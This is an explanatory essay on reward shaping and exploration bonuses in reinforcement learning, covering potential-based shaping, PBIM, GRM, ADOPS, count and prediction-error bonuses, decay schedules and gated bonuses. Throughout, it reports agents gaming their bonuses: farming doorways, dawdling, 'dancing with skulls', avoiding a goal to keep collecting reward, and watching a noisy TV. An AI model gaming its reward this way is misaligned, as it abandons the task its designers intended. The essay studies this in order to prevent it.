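The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Suppose two routes lead from the hall to the garden, and the bonuses add up to 0.3 on one and 0.1 on the other. In a task where the route with the smaller bonuses earns 0.1 more in task reward, the bonuses will make the agent choose the worse route. To rule this out in every task, the bonuses between any two states must add up to the same total by every route. The designer can then define Φ(*s*) as the total bonus earned on the way to *s* from some fixed state, and each bonus is a change in Φ. So a bonus that is safe in every task has to be potential-based.

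Grześ (2017) observes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and colleagues built their troublesome tasks by hand, choosing transition probabilities for which the bonus changes the policy. Grześ reached the same conclusion by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program, where potential-based bonuses drop out of the quantity to be maximised, whereas other bonuses generally remain in it.

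Despite the converse, a bonus that isn't potential-based can still be safe. The once-only bonus for entering rooms isn't potential-based, because a robot that tours the house earns 0.5 in bonuses and one that goes straight to its task may earn none. It is still safe wherever the reward for finishing the task is large enough and comes soon enough. A designer who sets a cap relies on knowing the size and timing of that reward. Potential-based shaping is useful when the designer doesn't know them.

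### What is left over when an episode ends

In most practical tasks the episodes end, and the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. The state in which an episode ends depends on the agent's actions, so this term can change the best policy.

Grześ gives an example with two goals. Reaching the good goal earns a task reward of 100, and its potential is 10. Reaching the bad goal earns no task reward, but its potential is 1,000. From a starting state with potential 0, one step to the good goal earns 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, and one step to the bad goal earns 1,000γ. The agent earns more by going to the bad goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and any discount factor a designer is likely to choose is above that.

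The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if the agent has run out of time in the middle of a room. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus for the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one step, because the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials.

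Without the correction, the leftover term works like a bonus for ending the episode in a high-scoring state. If no potential is negative, this bonus lies between zero and the largest potential, so the designer still has to compare the range of Φ with the task reward. In Grześ's example, the goals' potentials differ by 990, but their task rewards differ by only 100. *Tev* deliberately uses a progress bonus of this kind and relies on its limited size.

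### The five rooms with a potential

Suppose the potential in the five-room house is 0.1 times the number of different rooms the robot has visited in the episode. The state then has to include a record of those rooms. With γ = 1, the robot earns a bonus of 0.1 for entering a new room and no bonus for any other step, as it did with the once-only bonus. The correction changes only the end of the episode, when the potential drops to zero and the robot loses all the bonuses it has collected.

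| What the robot does in 100 steps | Return without the correction | Return with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in and out of one room 50 times | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tours all five rooms and ignores the task | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes straight to the task, entering no rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Tours all five rooms, then does the task | 1.5 | 1 |

Without the correction, the best policy visits every room before doing the task. The correction cancels what the robot gains from the tour, so the tour only delays the task reward, which discounting then reduces. ELLA removes the detour too, but its bonuses need a bound because an agent that fails keeps them. Here the designer could raise the potential to 100 per room, and the robot would earn 500 on its tour, lose 500 at the end, and still do best by going straight to the task.

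Discounting also reduces the bonus the robot keeps in the uncorrected version. With five rooms visited and γ = 0.99, the potential is 0.5, and the robot loses 1% of it, or 0.005, on each further step. A robot that tours the rooms and then waits until step 100 is left with about 0.18. The task reward is still worth 0.37 at step 100, so the robot has no reason to ignore the task. But if it could end the episode right after the tour, for instance by leaving the house, it would keep more than 0.45. The uncorrected version is therefore riskiest in tasks where the agent can fail early.

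### What the agent can learn from payments that cancel

When the bonuses add up to the same total in every failed episode, some algorithms learn nothing from them. With the correction, the bonuses still to come from a state *s* always add up to −Φ(*s*), whichever action the agent takes next. Under a basic policy-gradient method, their average effect on the policy is therefore zero until the agent earns some task reward. They have no effect at all on an algorithm that scores each attempt by its total reward, as some algorithms for training language models do.

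Algorithms that learn from one step at a time do respond to these bonuses. Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from each action in each state. After a step that earns *r*, it moves the estimate slightly towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A bonus therefore affects the estimate immediately, no matter how many steps pass before it is cancelled.

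But the designer can get the same effect without paying any bonus. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, compared two Q-learning agents. One earns potential-based bonuses and starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$. The other earns no bonuses and starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. The proof goes by induction:

1. Before any learning, neither agent has changed its estimates.
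2. Suppose that after some shared experience both have changed every estimate by the same amount. On the next step, the agent with bonuses gets γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) as part of its reward.
3. The other agent gets no bonus, but its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(*s′*), which enters the update multiplied by γ, and the estimate it is correcting is higher by Φ(*s*). Its update therefore contains the same γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).
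4. Both agents make the same update, so their changes remain equal after every step.

The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(*s*), which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates makes both agents behave the same way. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, and doing so except for an occasional random move. Wiewiora concluded that in a task with a discrete set of states, the designer might as well set the starting estimates and leave the reward unchanged.

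This supports the objection that the bonus adds little, since the agent gets a hint at the start and its experience gradually overwrites it. The hint can still be very useful when the task reward is sparse. If the robot's estimates rise towards the far end of the corridor, it will tend to walk that way from the first episode. But a poorly chosen potential can slow the agent down badly, even though it can't mislead the agent in the end. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic tasks with estimates that start too high, the time is only polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered.

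Ng and colleagues suggested that the ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the best return available from it. The best action then earns zero on average, and every worse action earns less, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes applying this idea to learning directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. The discount factor had to be raised again when the estimated values were too inaccurate. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the agent, so the practical question is how accurate an approximation has to be.

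### Making novelty bonuses cancel

So far the potential has been a fixed score for each state. Novelty bonuses don't fit this form, because they depend on what the agent has already seen. *Random network distillation* (RND), for example, trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which falls as the agent encounters similar observations again.

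Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to make such bonuses cancel without constructing a potential by hand. The method, PBIM, pays the original bonus $F_t$ at every step except the last. At the last step of an *N*-step episode, the agent pays it all back with interest:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n.$$

As in ELLA, the interest makes up for discounting, but here the agent also pays when it fails.

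This preserves the best policy because, after discounting, the final deduction cancels any bonus the agent earns from step *t* onward. Only the deduction for bonuses earned before *t* remains, and the agent can no longer change it. The argument fails if a later action can change an earlier bonus, so Forbes and colleagues assume that each bonus depends only on what the agent has done up to that point. RND meets this condition, but *empowerment* bonuses, which reward states according to how much the agent's future actions can influence, generally don't.

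Novelty bonuses are usually positive, so the agent gets small rewards throughout the episode and repays them in one large penalty at the end. It may learn at first that the places it reaches late are bad, although in an exploration task these are often the places it most needs to visit. A *normalised* version subtracts the running average of the bonuses from each one, so that both the bonuses and the final repayment average about zero.

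Forbes and colleagues also generalised PBIM to cancel each bonus after a delay of *D* steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With *D* = 0, the method cancels each bonus immediately, and with *D* longer than the episode, it is the same as PBIM. They called the general method GRM (generalized reward matching) and proved that it covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies.

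They tested these methods in an 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps and reaching the goal earns 1. The agent earned about α/*n* for its *n*th visit to a square in an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. They trained PPO for 10 million steps in each setting. The table gives results for the mildest and strongest of three settings, with training times in millions of steps.

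| Bonus | Training time, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Episode length afterwards | Training time, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Original bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, *D* = 10, normalised | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |

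In the strong setting, the agent learned to dawdle under the original bonus. Waiting one step reduces the task reward by at most 0.5%, or 0.005. Waiting on a square it has visited once earns 0.0125, and waiting there remains worthwhile until the fourth visit. The agent reached the goal, but it took 62 steps, while other agents took fewer than 40. In the mild setting, waiting one step reduces the task reward by up to 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, and the agent hardly dawdled.

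The normalised PBIM agent still took 51 steps in the strong setting, although the theorem guarantees that the shortest journey is the best policy. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the late repayment misled the agent so much that it could not find that policy in good time. Each result seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so the closer results might rank differently in another run.

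Forbes and colleagues regard the delay, which is the main objection to PBIM, as the method's main strength. An agent that can't easily connect a bonus with its repayment keeps exploring to earn the bonus until it has found the task reward. PPO as usually run gives distant rewards less weight and makes up the difference with its own estimates of future reward, so an early bonus counts for more than a late repayment until those estimates account for the repayment. The training times fit this explanation in the strong setting, where normalised PBIM needed about a fifth as many steps as the original bonus. In the mild setting it was slower than the original bonus, perhaps because the agent learned that the bonuses were worthless before it had solved the task.

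Subtracting each bonus sooner has the opposite drawback, because it can penalise the exploration that the bonus was meant to reward. With *D* = 1, an agent moving through equally novel places receives a bonus *F* and loses the previous one, *F*/γ, in the same step. At γ = 0.99, this is a net loss of about 1% of *F* per step, and the loss is largest in the most novel areas. Without normalisation, the *D* = 1 agent never learned the task in the middle setting (α = 0.02, γ = 0.995). In the strong setting it needed 5.86 million steps to learn it, but then made the shortest journeys of all, at 35.7 steps.

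A second test, cliff walking, needed no exploration bonus. The agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff, and the best route takes 13 steps. Q-learning without a bonus found it in about 500 episodes, while an agent with RND bonuses needed about 4,000 to do comparably well. The normalised cancelling methods learned at about the same rate as the agent without a bonus. Here cancellation kept an unneeded bonus from slowing learning, which is a weaker result than helping the agent find a reward it couldn't otherwise reach.

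### Long episodes and action-dependent shaping

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, tested the methods on a harder problem, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent rarely scores without some incentive to explore. The original RND bonus helps, but it also makes agents seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

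PBIM failed completely. In DoorKey with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.005 on the first step of a full-length episode leads to a penalty of about 3 on the last. An episode of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, and with the same γ, the final penalty for a first-step bonus would be more than $10^{19}$ times the bonus ($1/0.99^{4500}$). Forbes and colleagues observed final penalties of this size. The agents almost immediately began to choose the same action every time, which was to stand still, and never earned any task reward. Each PBIM version was run only once, but these penalties almost certainly caused the failure.

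GRM with *D* = 1 avoided the explosion, but over ten runs each, its normalised and unnormalised versions both scored significantly worse in this game than the original RND bonus (p = 0.009 and 0.031). The RND bonus did better even though it does not cancel out and so could in principle mislead the agent.

Forbes and colleagues argue that full cancellation is stricter than necessary. A bonus may favour some actions over others as long as it never makes a worse action look best. If the bonus equals the task reward, every reward doubles and the best policy stays the same. GRM would cancel this bonus and discard the information in it. The example is consistent with Ng and colleagues' converse, because a bonus copied from one task's reward can change the best policy in another task.

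Their alternative, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), corrects the bonus only where it would change the agent's choice. The agent keeps separate estimates for task reward and bonuses. Let $V_E$ be the task return it expects from its current state and $V_I$ the bonus return. Let $Q_E$ be the task return it expects after a particular action, which earns a bonus *F* and leads to state *s′*. The method compares the totals:

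$$\Omega = (V_E + V_I) - (Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')).$$

A positive Ω means that the action looks worse than the agent's usual behaviour once the bonuses count. ADOPS then adds a correction $F_2$ to the bonus:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\ \Omega - \varepsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E\\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E\end{cases}$$

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the agent usually expects 0.6 in task reward and 0.1 in bonuses, and an action would bring 0.5 and 0.4. The action is worse for the task, but its total of 0.9 beats the usual 0.7. ADOPS lowers the bonus by just over 0.2, which leaves the action slightly worse than usual. If an action is at least as good for the task but its total falls short, ADOPS raises the bonus to close the gap. It leaves all other bonuses alone.

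ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. But the proof requires estimates that are accurate, or become so during training, and an algorithm that never settles on an *unstable* policy, one that the agent would abandon after trying a particular change of action in a single state. The second requirement is mild, but the first is harder to meet in a sparse task. An agent that has never earned the task reward has no useful estimate of it, so ADOPS can't determine which actions the bonus should favour.

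A variant called ADOPES allows for this by starting with the unmodified bonus and phasing in the correction during training. Across 20 runs per method, all the ADOPS variants scored higher on average than the original RND bonus and significantly higher than GRM. ADOPES did best, and its advantage over RND was significant at p = 0.038. This is modest evidence of an improvement over RND, because the comparison covered several variants and only one game. The advantage over GRM is better established and suggests that in a long, sparse task an agent needs bonuses that aren't fully cancelled out later.

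## Letting the bonuses run out over training

A cap limits what an agent can earn from exploring in one episode, and potential-based shaping makes the bonuses in each episode cancel. Both apply throughout training, but a designer usually cares only about the policy the agent has at the end. That is a reason to limit the bonuses over training as a whole rather than in each episode. It may not matter if a robot spends its first thousand episodes exploring rooms, as long as the bonuses run out while it still has time to learn its task.

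### Bonuses that shrink with each visit

The simplest bonus of this kind is β/√*n* for the *n*th visit to a state, where β is a constant. Here *n* counts every visit since training began, whereas Forbes and colleagues restarted their DoorKey counts in every episode. The bonus falls to a tenth of its initial size by the hundredth visit and to a hundredth by the ten-thousandth. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits this form to Strehl and Littman (2008). It uses a square root because the likely error in an average of *n* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent could still be about that state.

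Each payment shrinks towards zero, but the total doesn't stay bounded:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 2\beta\sqrt{N}.$$

With β = 0.1, 10,000 visits to one state earn a total bonus of about 20, twenty times a task reward of 1. The total from a bonus of β/*n* also grows without limit, but far more slowly. The total is finite if the bonus shrinks fast enough, as with β/*n*², or if the agent earns it only once in each state over all of training.

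| Visits to one state | Latest payment, β/√*n* | Total, β/√*n* | Total, β/*n* | Total, once ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 19.9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 199.9 | 1.44 | 0.1 |

An unbounded total does limited harm because the agent's choice in any episode depends on the rewards still available in that episode. In the house with five rooms, the robot could collect 5.0 in bonuses per episode when each of its 50 entries earned 0.1. If the *n*th entry to a room instead earns 0.1/√*n* and the robot spreads its entries evenly over the rooms, it can collect about 2.5 in the first episode, 1.3 in the second and just under 1 in the third, from which point the task reward is worth more.

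In larger environments, the distraction can last much longer. An agent that collects β/√*n* at each of *H* steps earns about *H*β/√*n* per episode, which falls below the task reward *R* only when *n* exceeds (*H*β/*R*)². For 1,000-step episodes with β = 0.1 and *R* = 1, this threshold is 10,000 visits to every state. With a million states, the agent could spend ten billion steps collecting bonuses, and training may well end first.

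Giving each state's bonus only once in all of training provides a firmer guarantee. With *S* states, the agent can earn at most β*S* in total, so its bonuses can equal or exceed the task reward in at most β*S*/*R* episodes. In the house, this number is less than one, so this never happens. But the agent learns very little from a single bonus. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy only slightly after each batch of episodes, so the bonus for a room may be gone before the agent has learned the way back.

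Exact counts also need states that recur, and two screens of a video game are rarely identical. *Pseudo-counts*, which *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extends to neural networks, are calculated instead from a model that estimates how probable each observation is. Training the model once more on an observation raises that estimate. A rise of 10% gives a pseudo-count of about 10, while a rise of only 1% means the observation was already familiar and gives a pseudo-count of about 100.

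Counting visits over all of training has another weakness once every state is familiar. With β = 0.1, a state visited 10,000 times earns 0.00100 and its neighbour with 9,000 visits earns 0.00105, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the less familiar one. In *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) tried dividing the bonus by the square root of the number of visits in the current episode. They tested this in grid worlds like DoorKey, with three training runs per setting. In a task where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, PPO with plain counts didn't reach the best return within 30 million steps, but with the divided bonus it needed only 4 million. A limit over training seems to work better combined with a limit within each episode than on its own.

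### Why prediction errors may never run out

Bonuses based on prediction error should also fade, because an agent that has seen something often can predict it. But the designer has less control over how fast this happens. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it is unclear how fast a random network distillation (RND) bonus falls with repeated visits, because that depends on how the neural network learns. Designers also often rescale the bonus. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) divides it by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary, which keeps the bonus on a consistent scale but can partly offset its decline.

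More seriously, some errors don't shrink at all. Of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list, only a lack of data reliably goes away with experience. The others are randomness in what the agent is predicting, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best predictor.

The standard example of the second is the *noisy TV*, a screen that shows something random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a version of it in a 30 × 30 grid, where every visit to one half produces 200 new random binary digits. The best prediction for each digit is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whether the digit is 0 or 1. The total error, measured as Euclidean distance, therefore stays at √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the agent trains. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep earning that reward indefinitely.

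Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest away. An agent trained with PPO on this reward alone never found the goal. With an added bonus for prediction errors, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

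The television therefore seriously distracted agents but didn't hold them permanently, at least when they could also earn a task reward. Burda and colleagues had to contrive the experiment because they hadn't seen the effect in the games they had tested. Later that year, however, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reported a natural case in Montezuma's Revenge. The experimenters made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random, as is common in Atari tests, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Its final score averaged 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no exploration bonus and 8,152 for PPO with the RND bonus.

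The RND bonus avoids this trap because the agent predicts a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation. It still didn't run out in those experiments. Once the agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they began "dancing with skulls", jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. A television with an endless supply of new channels would presumably keep an RND agent watching too.

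Another early proposal was to ignore features the agent can't affect. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind, which are unpredictable but don't matter to the agent. The proposal doesn't help in the maze, because the agent changes the channel itself. The older remedy, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, is to reward *reductions* in prediction error. The agent can't get better at predicting static, so it earns nothing by watching it. Measuring improvement has tended to take a lot of computation, but this approach also limits the total reward, because prediction error can't fall below zero.

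### Potentials over the history of learning

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) prove a theorem about this kind of limit. They treat all of training as one long task, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its state includes the agent's current situation and *h*, the full history of the agent's observations, actions and rewards since training began. The learning algorithm is the policy in this task, because it maps that history to the next action.

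Lidayan and colleagues use the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed to show why an agent should be rewarded for gaining information. Eating the weed earns 21 per step. Reaching a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5, and the bush has a 10% chance of supplying 150 per step. The discount factor γ is 0.95. If the caterpillar stays on the weed forever, its return is 420. If it moves to the bush for good without first checking for food, its expected return is 280. If it tries the bush and goes back when it finds no food, its expected return is about 600. Many common algorithms in effect compare only fixed policies, like the first two, and overlook the benefit of changing behavior after learning something. An exploration bonus can make up for this.

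The bonus has the same form as ordinary potential-based shaping, but the potential depends on the history:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Lidayan and colleagues call this a BAMPF, short for BAMDP potential-based shaping function. In the house, φ could be 0.1 times the number of different rooms the robot has entered since training began. With γ = 1, this gives a once-ever bonus that totals 0.5 over training. Unlike the potentials of Grześ and of Forbes and colleagues, φ doesn't return to zero at the end of an episode. Lidayan and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because what the agent has learned is still valuable after the episode ends.

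Whether such a bonus is safe depends on what the designer is training. In *meta-learning*, the designer searches for a good learning algorithm, and the bonuses cancel out over that algorithm's whole lifetime, so any BAMPF leaves the best algorithm unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues tested this in ten runs per setting on a gambling machine with two arms, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each learner had ten pulls to find the better arm. Training produced good learners sooner when the potential was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever arm paid out first. When that number was added directly to the reward, training produced learners that stuck with their first winning arm even when it was the bad one.

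For ordinary training, where the aim is a good policy in a single task, more conditions are needed. Theorem 4.3 requires that φ is bounded and never decreases during training. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy for the task, and $\pi'_t$ a policy that the algorithm has arrived at by step *t* and that maximises the return with bonuses. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a training step *H* such that

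$$J(\pi'_t) > J(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > H.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Over an episode of *N* steps that starts at training step *t*, the bonuses telescope to $\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t)$. Every policy starts from the same history, so policies can differ in bonus only through the potential at the end of the episode.
2. A quantity that never falls and can't exceed some limit must converge. There is therefore a last point in training at which φ rises by ε or more.
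3. After that point, the chosen policy can raise φ by less than ε in an episode, and no alternative can lower it. The bonuses give the chosen policy an advantage of less than ε, so if it has the highest return with bonuses, its task return must be within ε of the best.

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, discounting lets the agent earn more by ending an episode early. With γ = 0.99, the leftover potential is worth 61% of φ after 50 steps but only 13% after 200. Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding to the final step of a short episode the bonuses that the missing steps would have brought if φ had stayed constant.

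Lidayan and colleagues list count-based rewards as a natural fit for the theorem, but whether they fit depends on the formula. The running total of β/√*n* bonuses never decreases, but it can't serve as the potential because it is unbounded. The number of states visited at least once works as the potential if there are finitely many states.

### A hundred levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea on a row of 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 at every pull. The learner was DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, and γ was 0.9. After 50 levers, pulling an old one earns a bonus of 0.9 × 50 − 50, or −5, while pulling a new one earns −4.1. New levers therefore earn a higher bonus until the agent has tried them all, after which every lever earns the same −10. Over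 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents without it, and still learned to pull the rewarding lever at every step.

For comparison, other agents earned a bonus of ten times the *entropy* of their last ten pulls, which measures how varied those pulls were. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, an agent whose last ten pulls were all on different levers earns a bonus of about 23 per step, more than twice the reward for pulling the right lever. This bonus never runs out, and those agents kept switching between the right lever and others.

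The lever task is an easy test of exploration. DQN chose at random on 5% of steps even late in training, so it would hit the right lever by luck about once in every 2,000 steps. Mountain Car, a standard test problem, is harder. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope, but to build up enough speed it must first climb the other. It earns −1 per step for up to 200 steps, and an episode ends early if it reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO with three bonuses based on the car's displacement, its horizontal distance from the lowest point, in ten runs each:

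| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Displacement, paid at every step | Travelled further early on, then avoided the flag to keep collecting |
| Ordinary potential equal to the displacement | Best policy unchanged, but no help in learning |
| Potential equal to the greatest displacement so far in training | Travelled further sooner and reached the flag sooner |

In the first case, the designers had multiplied the displacement by 4. Whenever the car's average displacement was above 0.25, each extra step earned more on average than the penalty of 1, so reaching the flag would have ended an episode that was still earning reward. The ordinary potential stopped the car from collecting reward this way, but the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back, which it has to do to reach the flag. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is why the potential didn't help. The third bonus avoided the problem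 because it used a record, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. It also moved only halfway towards each new record, because the car sometimes set one by luck before it could repeat it.

These results favour the third bonus, but they come from a small problem in which the designers knew that distance from the bottom mattered. Prediction-error bonuses are harder to convert, because errors go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues split such a bonus into an ordinary potential, based on the errors of a *fixed* model, and a history potential, based on the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples. They tested this in a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a "television" near the start. Q-learning agents given a large enough prediction-error bonus reliably settled on watching television. Agents given the converted bonus didn't get stuck,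 and they found the reward sooner than agents without any bonus.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 4.3 guarantees that *H* exists but doesn't give its value. The designer can limit the number of distracted episodes, but not when they happen. A potential that ranges from 0 to 100 can rise by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes. If the agent always followed the policy with the highest total return, it could give up a task reward of 1 or more in at most 100 episodes. But the last of these might come after a million other episodes, when the agent first comes across a new part of the environment. Multiplying the potential by ten multiplies the maximum number of these episodes by ten. The theorem holds at any scale, so it can't be used to choose the size of the bonus for a training run of fixed length.

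The more serious gap is that the theorem concerns policies that maximise the return, and a learning algorithm may never find one. Suppose the robot has practised touring the rooms so often that it almost never does anything else, and it has yet to complete its task. Once the bonuses run out, nothing it tries earns a reward. A policy-gradient agent has nothing to learn from when all its returns are the same, so the robot may go on touring for no reward, with its task still not done.

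An agent with a per-episode cap on its bonuses can also settle into a habit before it finds the task reward, but it can still earn bonuses for exploring in every episode. Once bonuses have run out over training, an agent that hasn't found the task reward can only find it by chance.

### Reducing the weight on a schedule

The most direct way to make bonuses run out is to multiply them by a weight that falls during training. The agent trains on $R + \beta_t B$, where $\beta_t$ starts high and ends near zero. This works with any bonus, including prediction errors that never shrink. It also lets the designer choose when the bonuses run out, which Theorem 4.3 does not specify.

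Andres and colleagues used the schedule

$$\beta_t = \beta_{\text{end}} + \frac{\beta_{\text{start}} - \beta_{\text{end}}}{\left(1 + e^{-16b(1 - t/T)}\right)^{20}}$$

where *T* is the planned number of training steps and *b* sets how smoothly the weight falls. With their choices of *b* = 0.5 and a final weight of 1% of the first, the weight is still at about 70% halfway through training, but drops to 9% at the three-quarter mark.

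The experiments compared the falling weight with a fixed one for three bonuses: visit counts, RND, and RIDE, which rewards actions that change the agent's learned description of its surroundings. The table shows how many million steps PPO took to reach 95% of the best return, first with the fixed weight and then with the falling one.

| Task | Counts | RND | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small rooms | 0.86 → 0.83 | 3.78 → 3.94 | 1.82 → 2.14 |
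| Ten small rooms | 1.78 → 1.67 | 7.79 → 5.99 | 2.14 → 1.96 |
| Seven larger rooms | Over 30 for both | Over 30 for both | 3.68 → 3.49 |
| Corridor with a key | Over 30 → 22.49 | 9.72 → 8.07 | 4.39 → 3.87 |
| Maze with hidden keys | Over 50 for both | Over 50 for both | 25.87 → 20.84 |

Andres and colleagues conclude that the schedule brought significant gains in almost all cases. By this measure, it was faster in nine of the eleven cases that either version solved, but it was faster in only six when measured by the time taken to reach the full best return. The timing also casts doubt on whether lowering the weight caused the gains. If the schedule spanned the whole training budget, the weight was still above 90% of its starting value when most of these agents learned the task. It had fallen further in only two cases, to about 9% for counts in the corridor and about 83% for RIDE in the maze.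 With three runs per setting, many of the smaller differences could be chance.

Other comparisons also favour a falling weight. *ICPO* (2025), which trains language models with a bonus based on their own confidence, compared four schedules. Every schedule that lowered the weight did better than the one that didn't, and the best raised it gradually first. Starting with the bonus at full weight seems to have pushed the early updates in a poor direction. *AlphaSAGE* (2025), a system that searches for formulas to predict share prices, did better when the weight on novelty fell than when it stayed constant, and a linear decline worked about as well as an exponential one.

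How fast the bonus declines can matter much more than the shape of the decline. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) tested different rates in a grid world with twelve rooms. At the faster rate, the bonus had sometimes almost disappeared before the agent found any goal, and the agent then struggled to learn anything useful. At half that rate, the bonus was still large late in training, which drew the agent away from the task reward and slowed its convergence.

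A designer therefore has to predict how long the agent will need the bonus. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) shows that this depends on the quality of the bonus. Its agents learned to control simulated bodies and earned a bonus for behaving like an expert. When the expert was poor, a fast decline worked best, because the agent soon had nothing more to gain from imitation. When the expert was nearly as good as an ordinary trained agent, a slow decline was better. The experimenters could choose suitable rates because they knew how good each expert was. A designer lacks this knowledge in a task that no agent has yet solved, and a schedule fixed in advance will withdraw the bonus even if the agent has never earned the task reward.

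## Making the bonus depend on success at the task

A *gated bonus* depends on results rather than on a schedule. The agent receives it only in an episode that also earns task reward, so a failed episode earns no bonus, however much the agent explored. Designers who use gates think exploration is worth rewarding only when it serves the task. For example, an agent earns a bonus for a web search that leads to the right answer, but not for twenty searches followed by a wrong answer.

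Most of the gated designs described here date from 2025 and 2026 and are used to train language models. A gate suits these models because they usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt, when the program has already checked whether the answer was right.

### How a gate works

Let *R* be the task reward an episode earns and *b* the bonus, expressed as a fraction of it. The agent trains on

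$$R(1+b).$$

If *R* is 0, the product is 0 for any *b*. Some designers instead add a bonus only when the answer is correct, which gives the same result if *R* is always 0 or 1.

The five-room house illustrates what this changes, assuming the robot again earns 0.1 each time it enters a room and the task takes 30 of its 100 steps.

| What the robot does in 100 steps | Return without a gate | Return with a gate |
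|---|---|---|
| Farms one doorway throughout | 5.0 | 0 |
| Does the task and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Farms for 70 steps, then does the task | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With the gate, the robot no longer has a reason to skip the task, but it still does best by farming the bonus for 70 steps and finishing the task just before time runs out.

ELLA instead takes bonuses back after a success but not after a failure, so it needs a strict limit on their size. A bonus given only after a success can be any size without making failure more rewarding than success, but an agent that always fails never receives it.

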